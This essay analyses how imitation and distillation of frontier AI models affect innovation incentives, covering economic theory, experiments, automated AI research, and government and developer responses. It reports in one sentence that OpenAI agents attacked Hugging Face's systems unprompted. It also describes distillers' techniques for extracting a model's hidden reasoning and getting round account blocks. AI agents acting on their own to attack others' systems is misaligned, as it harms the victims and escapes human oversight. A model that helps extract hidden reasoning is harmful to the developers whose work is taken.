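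If Intel had been a monopolist, its processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster. Prices would also have been 50 percent higher, leaving customers worse off by about $12 billion a year despite the better processors.

Intel would have innovated faster as a monopolist because processors last for years. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so Intel competed with the processors it had already sold. Even a monopolist would have had to make something better to get those customers to buy again, and higher prices would have made each upgrade more profitable.

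An AI customer who pays by the token buys again with every request, so a monopolist could keep earning from an old model without improving it. Goettler and Gordon found that the effect of competition reversed if they ignored how durable products affect demand. They also found that a monopolist would innovate more slowly than the two rivals if enough new customers were entering the market, as they have been in AI. Both findings suggest that competition does more for innovation in AI than it did in processors. Open-weight models are an exception. Customers can keep using them indefinitely, so developers have to offer something better to win those customers.

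The simulations also varied how much the trailing company could learn from the leader. With no such spillovers, the trailing company eventually gave up, and with large ones, the leader had little reason to stay ahead. In both cases a monopolist innovated faster than two rivals, but with moderate spillovers the rivals innovated faster. This more realistic simulation of a real industry therefore shows the same pattern as the step-by-step theory.

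Griffith and Van Reenen describe a second study of hard disk drives, in which Igami and Uetake examined how the number of competitors affected innovation from 1996 to 2016, a period when mergers reduced the industry to three companies. They estimated that innovation increases when a market goes from one company to two and from two to three, but the effect beyond three is unclear. If frontier AI is similar, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may already provide most of the possible competitive pressure, and another close rival would add little.

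### Experiments on protection and disclosure

Lampert and colleagues tested protection directly in a laboratory game. Participants searched a board of hexagons for treasures hidden in groups of three. The first treasure found in a group was worth 320 points and stood for a breakthrough. The other two were worth 80 points each but much easier to find, because they lay next to the first. Each search took between 5 and 35 points off a participant's score.

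The researchers recruited 154 people. 120 played in groups of four, and the rest played alone as a comparison. In half of the groups, only the person who found the first treasure could search around it, while in the other half anyone could. In theory, this exclusive right should make people search more for first treasures and less for the others.

| | With protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
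| Chose to search for a first treasure | 60% | 53% |
| Chose to search for later treasures | 78% | 90% |
| Searches per treasure found | about 7 | 8.4 |

The drop in later searches was statistically significant, but the difference in searches for first treasures was not. Lampert and colleagues think that players cared more about how often they found something than about how much it was worth. In support, they found that people playing alone searched about as often when a first treasure was worth 260 points as when it was worth 320. Protection did make searching more efficient, because players stopped digging in the same places as their rivals.

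The experiment tests a milder form of imitation than the one AI developers fear. Even without protection, the finder of a first treasure kept all 320 points, and competitors could take only the smaller prizes around it. But a follower that matches an AI model also reduces what the leader earns from the original breakthrough. Companies that spend billions of dollars also study the likely returns beforehand, while the players had to learn the odds during the game. Two earlier experiments found that protection reduced the quantity and quality of innovations, but two others found little or no effect.

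Sharing discoveries can also help other people improve on them, regardless of how it affects the reward. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied how people break records in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1. Their best evidence on openness comes from a series of 19 programming contests. In the early contests, everyone could see the leading solutions immediately. In later contests, solutions were secret for the first two days and then published. Open periods produced about 2.3 times as many new records as secret periods of the same length.

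Yin and Wang explain this by distinguishing small improvements to the best solution from new attempts. Contestants who can see the best solution can improve one part of it at a time, while the others have to improve their own weaker solution or try something radically different. In data science contests with secret solutions, the current record holder therefore kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances fell steadily.

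The contest results suggest that AI developers with access to their own best models have a similar advantage over outsiders, and that open development should produce new records faster. But the contests measure only the benefit of sharing. Contestants don't have to earn back billions of dollars, so the results cannot show how many companies would enter an AI race if everyone could see their solutions. Counting records also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a major breakthrough.

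### How well the theories fit frontier AI

Frontier AI has several features that these theories require. Rounds of competition are short, so a developer can seldom count on continued income from its old model, which weakens the replacement effect. Only a few companies compete at the frontier, and they watch each other closely. Progress is cumulative because developers build on published methods and use older models to help train new ones.

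But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are already close to level even without followers copying the leader, so easier imitation can do little to bring rivals level more often. They would probably belong in the lower rows of the table of frontier advances, where making imitation even easier slows progress.

A cheap follower can still strengthen the escape-competition effect. Suppose three developers with equally capable models each earn $200 million a month, and any of them could earn $500 million by moving ahead, a gain of $300 million. If a follower released a free copy of the current model, their present earnings might fall to zero and the earnings from moving ahead to $400 million. The gain would then be $400 million a month, a third more than before. But if the follower would also match the next model quickly, the gain would not last long enough to justify the investment.

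The theory also assumes that a follower who copies the leader becomes its equal, which distillation rarely achieves. A copier that remains months behind takes some of the leader's income from older and easier work but is not a serious contender for the next breakthrough. It therefore adds less competition for that breakthrough than the theory assumes, though it may also take less of the income from the leader's newest model.

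Gilbert's survey gives another reason for caution. He concluded that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor has exclusive rights to use the innovation, and generally weakens it when others may develop the same thing. No AI developer has an exclusive right to a level of capability, but both rules have important exceptions, so this does not settle the matter for AI.

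These theories also generally assume that a firm can pay for any research that looks profitable. In the twelve-month example, the developer whose old model has been matched by rivals has a good reason to build a new one but no income from the old one to pay for it. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a 2020 study of American cartels by Kang, who found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors had broken them up. Kang attributed this to the extra money available for research. Rents can therefore fund innovation even where they weaken the incentive to innovate.

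Finally, in the step-by-step theory, a given amount of effort costs the same at every step, while frontier AI models have become much more expensive. The $3 billion model in the example needs a six-month lead to break even, but a successor that costs $6 billion and earns $750 million a month needs eight months. A lag that encourages investment in one generation can therefore be too short for the next, even if followers catch up no faster.

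## Reasons to invest that do not depend on current profits

If frontier models keep getting more expensive, rents may one day be too small to pay for the next one. A company may still build an unprofitable model because it expects a much larger prize later, earns money from related products, or fears what will happen if a rival wins. A government may pay because it does not want another country to lead. These motives count against the fourth premise of the argument about leads, which is that nothing besides rents would pay for the next model. Fast imitation weakens some of them much more than others.

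### A lead that compounds

Developers increasingly use their own models to do AI research. A better model can speed up work on its successor, so a small lead may grow.

Suppose two developers measure capability with a score, and each can add as many points in a year as the model it uses for research has at the start of that year. The leader begins with 120 points and the follower with 100. In the last column, the follower uses a copy of the leader's best model for research, so it adds as many points as the leader does.

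| | Leader | Follower using its own model | Follower using the leader's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 240 | 200 | 220 |
| After 2 years | 480 | 400 | 460 |
| After 3 years | 960 | 800 | 940 |

The gap between the leader and the follower grows from 20 points to 160 if the follower doesn't copy, but stays at 20 if it does. A 20-point gap matters less as the scores rise. If the follower could also sell the copy as its own product, the gap would disappear.

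Even without copying, the lead does not get longer in months, since the follower reaches each of the leader's scores about three months late at both the start and the end. Those three months become more valuable because the models improve by more points in that time later on, and rents depend on the difference in value between the models. For the lead to lengthen in months, the leader has to use its lead to get something the follower then lacks, such as chips or researchers. With copying, the follower is only eleven days behind after three years.

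### Automated research at Anthropic

Anthropic has told investors that it is pursuing this prize. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in its registration statement as "closing the loop", meaning having AI models design and train their successors. He adds that, according to the filing, Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose which problems to work on. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about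 20 percent of the time.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. It examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

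The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes rivals could copy some of what makes its research faster.

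Anthropic's rivals also use AI for research, so faster research at Anthropic does not mean its lead is growing. Willison (2026) noticed a sharp rise in AI spending per researcher in late July. His best guess is that it began when OpenAI's staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If all the leading developers speed up equally, each has to invest to keep its place, but none extends its lead.

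### How far chips limit a copied researcher

A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

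speed of research = √(labour × computing power).

A developer needs four to nine times as much labour to make research two to three times as fast with the same computing power. The labour required also keeps rising, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic now gets ten times as much research labour as it would without AI, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times as much.

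Under the same formula, a follower with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of its computing power would work at only 32 percent of the leader's speed, which limits what it gains from copying a research model. In practice it would have less labour too, since automated researchers also run on chips. The table assumes that the follower can use its copy as intensively as the leader does, but few real followers could.

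Compounding may also slow down if people still have to do part of the work. Anthropic reports that checking code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only five times as fast.

### The value of an uncertain prize

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will do nearly all AI research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60 percent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower change. In a debate hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo,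 put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

A company can share Erdil's doubts and still have a strong reason to invest. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance that automated research arrives before 2029, and a one-in-three chance that it would be first if so. If being first would bring in $3 trillion, the expected value is $200 billion before discounting for the wait. But if rivals could copy the automated researcher within weeks, being first might bring in only $150 billion, and the expected value would fall to $10 billion.

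The motive is much weaker if automation takes until 2040. An investor who wants a return of 20 percent a year would pay only about $8 today for $100 in fourteen years. A few months' lead in 2026 is also a poor guide to who will be ahead in 2040.

Followers that copy released models do little to weaken a leader's incentive to invest for later gains, as long as they can't obtain the leader's research model and the chips to run it. A company seeking those gains might therefore keep training better models while selling fewer of them.

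### Complementary products

Some companies sell products, such as cloud computing, that people use together with AI models. Suppose a better model would cost $5 billion to build and would raise profits across the cloud industry by $20 billion, whoever built it. A provider with 30 percent of the market would gain $6 billion, so it could build the model, give it away and still make $1 billion. A provider with 20 percent would gain only $4 billion, so it would rather let another company pay for the model.

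The larger provider loses nothing when others copy its model, because every copy needs chips to run on. It may gain if cheaper models increase usage. A chip maker is in the same position. A phone maker is more exposed, because a good assistant increases its sales only if other phones lack an equally good one. Advertising falls in between, because a company that uses AI to choose what its users see keeps its advertising income when a rival copies the model, unless the rival also attracts its users.

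Google and Meta both earn money from chips that they don't use to develop frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. About half of Google's computing power went to its cloud business, which includes sales of Gemini to companies. In mid-2025, Meta was using roughly half of its computing power to recommend posts and advertisements. These other uses make buying many chips less risky, because the chips can still earn money if a new model disappoints.

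A company can earn money from complements, such as computing power, without building the best model. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor. In 2026, Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. xAI still planned to expand Colossus 2, so it had not given up on its own models, but the deal let it profit from a rival's success with chips it could have used for research.

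Complementary income gives companies a reliable reason to want better models, but they may not pay to develop them. If several cloud companies would each gain from a new model, each may wait for another to build it.

### State support and national rivalry

A government doesn't have to recover its spending from customers, so it may invest in a model to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, for example. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. A country that repairs its software first is safer even if an adversary later gets an equally good model. If the country expects adversaries to build similar models, investing is more urgent because it has less time to finish the repairs.

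Imitation is a bigger problem when a government wants superiority over another country. If an adversary can steal or reproduce each new model within weeks, expensive research gives a country no lasting military advantage. Unlike ordinary developers, governments can use a model in secret and never sell access to it. Secrecy prevents distillation, but adversaries can still steal the model and researchers can still move elsewhere.

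National rivalry may last a long time, and a government that would accept a shared halt may keep spending, because neither side can easily verify that the other has stopped. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

But state support doesn't necessarily pay for frontier models. A government that mainly wants useful AI for its own industries can subsidise followers, which costs much less. The Chinese state support that Fedasiuk complains about helps companies win customers with capabilities that others developed first. Large cloud companies, not governments, have led spending on AI chips and data centres so far. Public funding of frontier models on the scale that Ball and Francis discuss is still mostly a proposal.

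### Fear of a rival winning

A developer may also invest because it thinks the world, or its own country, would be worse off if someone else built powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) analyses this kind of race with a theoretical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level set by chance and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

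A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it may have to take risks to do so. If it is ahead by a margin Δ, its safety level is

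*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The second team would prefer nearly a one-in-five chance of success to certain defeat, so the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.3. If enmity were only 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6.

The theoretical model does not include research budgets, but its teams accept a risk of disaster to improve their chances of winning. They accept more risk when the race is closer, even though their own success is worth the same to them, because they dislike a rival's success. A developer that fears a rival's success could similarly spend more on research than its AI model would ever earn.

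The comparison between risk and money no longer holds when more teams join. If capability levels range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each of two teams chooses a safety level of 0.5, while each of five teams chooses 0.2. A team that cuts safety suffers for it only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. A company pays for its research whether it wins or not, so more rivals may discourage spending while encouraging carelessness.

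Imitation affects the fear of losing in two opposite ways. A follower that copies the leader narrows the gap, so the leader has to try harder to stay ahead. But if a loser can soon copy the winner's AI, losing is less frightening, and enmity falls. This second effect should be strong for a company that fears losing customers but weak for one that fears a reckless rival, because copying that rival's AI afterwards doesn't undo an accident.

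Anthropic's public reasoning is closer to fear of a reckless rival. The company says slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible, but could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This reasoning also justifies the investment it needs to compete, so outsiders can't easily separate the fear from the commercial interest.

### Motive and money

Even a company with an excellent reason to invest needs the money to do it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. Its third-quarter costs, including research, were about $14.5 billion, excluding share-based pay and donation charges, which used no cash. At that rate of spending, the money would last a little over two years with no revenue, or more than five years if revenue fell by half. Anthropic could therefore train several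 more models even after losing much of its income to imitators.

Anthropic's shareholders could not easily stop it. According to its registration statement, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A company owned by the founders will hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

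But investors don't have to give the company more money. In June, PitchBook considered what Anthropic's filing would have to show to justify a value of $965 billion. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year and expect profits to stay level, a company at that price has to earn $96.5 billion a year indefinitely. If faster imitation halved the profit they expect, the company would be worth about $480 billion, and it would have to sell about 10 percent of itself instead of 5 percent to raise another $50 billion.

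Outside capital lets a developer spend money for years before it makes a profit, but most investors provide it because they expect rents later. Some may have other reasons. According to Anthropic's filing, strategic business partners hold most of its non-voting shares. A partner that also sells computing power to Anthropic can gain from Anthropic's growth even if the shares do badly. Its support rests partly on income from those sales, although it still depends on Anthropic being able to pay its bills.

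### What each motive could pay for

Staying at the frontier is already expensive. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Industry-wide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's output.

Income from complementary products could probably support one or two frontier developers at today's scale, even without rents on models. Google is the most likely candidate because it has its own chips and a large cloud business. Such companies could not easily spend much more, since AI spending already takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. They might also decide that a model slightly behind the frontier is good enough for their other products.

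The United States could afford to replace a single developer's budget. OpenAI's budget of $50 billion is about 0.15 percent of American national income. Replacing the whole industry's spending would take about 3 percent, roughly what the country spends on its armed forces. A government would probably do that only if it saw AI as comparably important to national security.

Hope of a later reward and fear of a rival could keep Anthropic investing, but they provide no income, so the investment could last only until its cash runs out, or longer if investors share the hope. Convincing evidence that rivals can copy automated researchers would weaken that hope and make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money.

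None of these sources could sustain the recent rate of growth for long. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold each year, partly because it has taken a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of those chips, growth at that rate would require total spending to more than double every year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth, and even then someone would have to collect enough of the gains to pay for the chips. If spending stayed level, companies could still add chips each year and train better models, but more slowly.

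## How leading developers and governments respond to imitation

Leading developers partly control the imitation lag, which was fixed in the examples so far. They decide when to release a model, who may use it and how much of its reasoning to show. Governments can also make copying harder or riskier.

Most defences cost the leader some sales. Suppose a model earns the same rent every month until followers match it after *L* months. A defence that adds *d* months to the lag but gives up a share *a* of the rent pays for itself if

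(1 − *a*) × (*L* + *d*) > *L*.

A defence that costs 10 percent of the rent has to delay followers by about two weeks to break even if the lag is four months, and by nearly four weeks if the lag is eight months. The same delay is therefore worth more to a developer with a short lead.

### Releasing models faster

Suppose a leader's research adds 2 points a month to its capability score, and a follower matches each model four months after its release.

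| Months between releases | Improvement per release | Share of time ahead | Lead while ahead | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 points | 50% | 16 points | 8 points |
| 4 | 8 points | 100% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 2 | 4 points | 100% | 8 points | 8 points |

A leader that releases models more often always has something its follower can't match, but its average lead stays the same. Only faster research or slower copying would increase the lead. Frequent releases raise the follower's costs, because it has to collect new data and train again for each model, or skip some and fall further behind. They also give distillers a better model to copy sooner, as MiniMax showed when it quickly switched to a new Claude model.

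Unlike most of the other responses, this one keeps money in capability research. However, the leading developer must test more often and has less time to sell each model.

### Limiting who may use the best models

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic said it wanted defenders to have it first. The limit also kept the model away from distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs.

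The cost of restricting access to a new model depends on what ends the developer's lead. Suppose the model would earn $500 million a month, and another frontier developer will match it in eight months through its own research. Keeping the model from the public for two months then costs $1 billion. If the only threat is a distiller that needs eight months from general release to copy the model, the same delay postpones the income but doesn't reduce it. Restricting access is therefore expensive for a developer with close rivals at the frontier, and all the current leaders have such rivals.

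*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes that the US government pay developers to delay public releases. The Pentagon would place staff inside frontier companies to spot important new capabilities early, then negotiate a period of exclusive use before the public release. An "overmatch premium" would compensate the developer for lost revenue. An executive order already provides for voluntary early federal access to some models for up to 30 days. At $500 million a month, the premium for a 30-day delay would be up to about $500 million for one model. Public money would replace some of the rent from customers, but the developer could still lose staff and market position to rivals that did not wait.

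### Hiding reasoning and blocking accounts

The reasoning a model writes before it answers makes good training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that developers typically obscure the full reasoning, and that distillers may try to recover it by telling the model to explain each step, asking it to correct a draft chain of reasoning, or having it grade an answer and explain the grade. Ordinary customers make the same requests for good reasons, so developers struggle to tell abuse from normal use.

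Hiding a model's reasoning raises a follower's costs and probably lengthens the developer's lead a little, without taking much money from capability research. But customers lose a way to check the model's work, and researchers lose material to study. According to Interconnects, some prominent early research built on Gemini's visible reasoning, but Google quickly hid it, probably for fear of distillation.

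Developers also look for suspicious accounts and close them. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detection system flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Closing every flagged account would shut out 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 ordinary customers, so more than four-fifths of the closures would be mistakes. Toner warned the Senate that many measures against distillation would hinder normal use in this way.

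According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies that distill models switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one, and spread their requests across cloud providers and resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to prevent.

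Companies can more easily detect a campaign that targets several of them if they compare records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law and through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing takes little effort, but Toner reports that company lawyers advise limiting it in case it breaches antitrust law. Toner asked the Department of Justice to make clear that companies may cooperate on defence. The guidance would have to be narrow, because rivals that discuss security could be tempted to discuss prices or release dates too.

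### Building products around the model

A developer can also accept that followers will match its model and try to keep its customers with products that are hard to replace, such as Claude Code. Such products let the developer keep earning income from its lead after followers catch up, but they don't slow the followers down.

Faster imitation can also draw money away from capability. Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on either a better model or a product. The better model would add $200 million a month until followers matched it. The product would keep bringing in $150 million a month for a year after that, for a total of $1.8 billion. If followers take ten months to match the model, it brings in $2 billion and is the better choice. If they take four months, it brings in only $800 million, and the developer would choose the product.

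### What governments have done

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls companies' own defences necessary but insufficient. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation on April 23. In a follow-up with the same title, IAPS argued that the government still needed specific ways to hold distillers accountable and a policy linking distillation to China's access to advanced chips.

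The agencies' September advisory recommends that American developers watch for suspicious behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage or subscriptions with far more use than the fee would normally buy. It also advises them to share information with each other, cloud providers and resellers, and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful.

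Altered answers could raise a follower's costs considerably, because it may not discover the problem until it has trained on them. But the agencies also report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such defences. A wrongly suspected customer would unknowingly pay for deliberately degraded answers, which is arguably worse than having an account closed. A developer that made this mistake often could lose the trust of customers who use its models for important work.

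Congress has considered stronger measures, mainly the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article from July, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill without objection. It would create a public list of companies that extract capabilities from American models. Critics object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. They want it to cover only systematic extraction combined with deliberate account fraud, require a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and protect open-source development and safety research.

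The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. A more modest bipartisan proposal followed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both houses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

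The administration can also act without Congress. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built models on "theft", as Fedasiuk recounts. In November, Hansen was still calling for the government to add laboratories implicated in distillation to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. China could retaliate against sanctions, since it has warned of countermeasures, according to Martindale.

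Most of what the government has adopted is advice, and the strongest measures are still threats or proposals, but they could matter. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggests that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could push Chinese models up to nine months behind. If that happened, it would be hard to separate the effect of the crackdown from that of a chip shortage.

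### The case for protection

One of the October bill's sponsors made the argument about leads almost directly, telling Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Hansen argues instead that keeping American technology from foreign companies would give American developers more time to make their models safe.

SCSP emphasises that copying can have lasting effects. A model trained on Claude's answers keeps what it has learned after Anthropic closes the accounts used to collect them, so stopping a campaign late protects only later models. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can build on the model, including the Chinese state, which already uses DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

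SCSP also charts American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP cautions that the scores cannot separate copying from genuine Chinese progress. The gap widened in 2025 even though the agencies say large distillation campaigns had been running since at least late 2024. This suggests that distillation alone does not determine the gap, though it might have widened even more without those campaigns.

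Fedasiuk wants sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. He considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Even an enforceable ban, he argues, would protect two or three large developers and harm everyone else who adapts their work. He believes the United States already has the legal powers to punish fraud.

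That narrower policy, which targets only fraud, is easier to defend but would lengthen the lead by less. If a third of the help followers get from distillation came through fake accounts, and the rest through open models, purchased conversations and other lawful or untraceable sources, even perfect enforcement against fraud would leave two-thirds of that help in place.

### The case for restraint

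Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, agrees that developers should be able to stop people from extracting reasoning they meant to hide. He would call such extraction jailbreaking or abuse instead of a "distillation attack", because that phrase makes all distillation look bad. He mainly fears a rule that makes Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use in the United States. He thinks no bill would ban open models outright, but vague liability and difficult paperwork could have much the same effect on small contributors.

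Western academics and small companies would lose most, because nothing could immediately replace the Chinese models they use. Lambert estimates that building replacements and getting people to adopt them would take at least six months, and many researchers would have moved to closed systems by then. Chinese companies would probably keep distilling. A rule like this could reduce the spread of ideas from followers to leaders and do little to extend the leaders' advantage.

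He also relays an argument from the investor Kevin Xu that distillation may help the leaders in the long run. A company that depends on copying may never learn the techniques it would need to take the lead, and cutting it off would force it to learn them. The argument is speculative, and it fits poorly with the evidence that Moonshot and DeepSeek already do serious research of their own.

Toner objects to making distillation the priority, because a thief who obtains a model's weights gains far more than a distiller does. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. In 2026 a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers, exposed four terabytes of data, and a court convicted a former Google employee of stealing files, many of them about the company's AI chips. The more time a security team spends looking for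 distillers, the less it has for spies and for people who use models to attack computer systems. Toner therefore favours measures that help against several threats at once, such as better monitoring for misuse and closer cooperation between companies and the government.

Toner also warned that developers should not use intellectual property as an excuse to hide information about risks. Test results and safety plans overlap very little with the secrets a follower wants, such as training methods and data.

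*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, suggests a compromise in which leading developers would sell approved companies the right to distil their models, with access that trails the frontier by a chosen period. Part of the imitation lag would then be set by contract, and the leader would earn some income from being copied. But unauthorised distillation is so cheap that followers would not pay much for a licence unless enforcement stopped them from distilling without one, or the licence included something they could not otherwise get, such as the models' full reasoning.

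### Slowing the frontier on purpose

Some people who want to protect the American lead also want frontier AI to advance more slowly. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes China.

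Anthropic unilaterally delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

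If the delay pushed back the next release by the full six weeks, it would use up 45 percent of the 93-day lead over open-weight models that Raschka measured in early December. But the loss might be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so improved methods can make up much of the time.

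Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. Lifland's group expects the longer period to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The group expects the 14-day period to delay it by about two weeks. A short wait can have a larger effect than a longer pause in training because it recurs with every model.

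Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. This is only weak evidence that the delay would do little harm to Anthropic's business, since the shares had been volatile and the essay announcing the delay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

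The delay may even protect Anthropic's lead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a lead is illusory if a rival can steal the weights or copy the methods overnight, so time spent on security makes the remaining lead more reliable. Unlike most defences against distillation, better weight security doesn't inconvenience customers.

### Whether followers would slow down too

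Political opponents of a slowdown fear that China would catch up. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Chinese state media article, Qi (2026) cites House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the United States cannot have a moratorium without losing its edge. The Chinese experts in the article see calls for a slowdown as another attempt to preserve the American lead.

In their December essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that today's gap can't settle this dispute, because the relevant gap is the one that would exist if American developers slowed down. That gap depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much comes from the United States. Their second category includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments,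 espionage, returning researchers, and the help Chinese developers get from using American models in their work.

The effect of an American slowdown on China depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. Suppose both countries' best models normally improve by 10 points a month and the Chinese model is 40 points, or four months, behind. If American developers halve their pace, the part of Chinese progress that depends on American models also slows by half, while the rest continues as before.

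| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American models | Chinese improvement per month | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 10 points | China ahead by 20 |
| Half | 7.5 points | 25 points | 10 points |
| All | 5 points | 40 points | 40 points |

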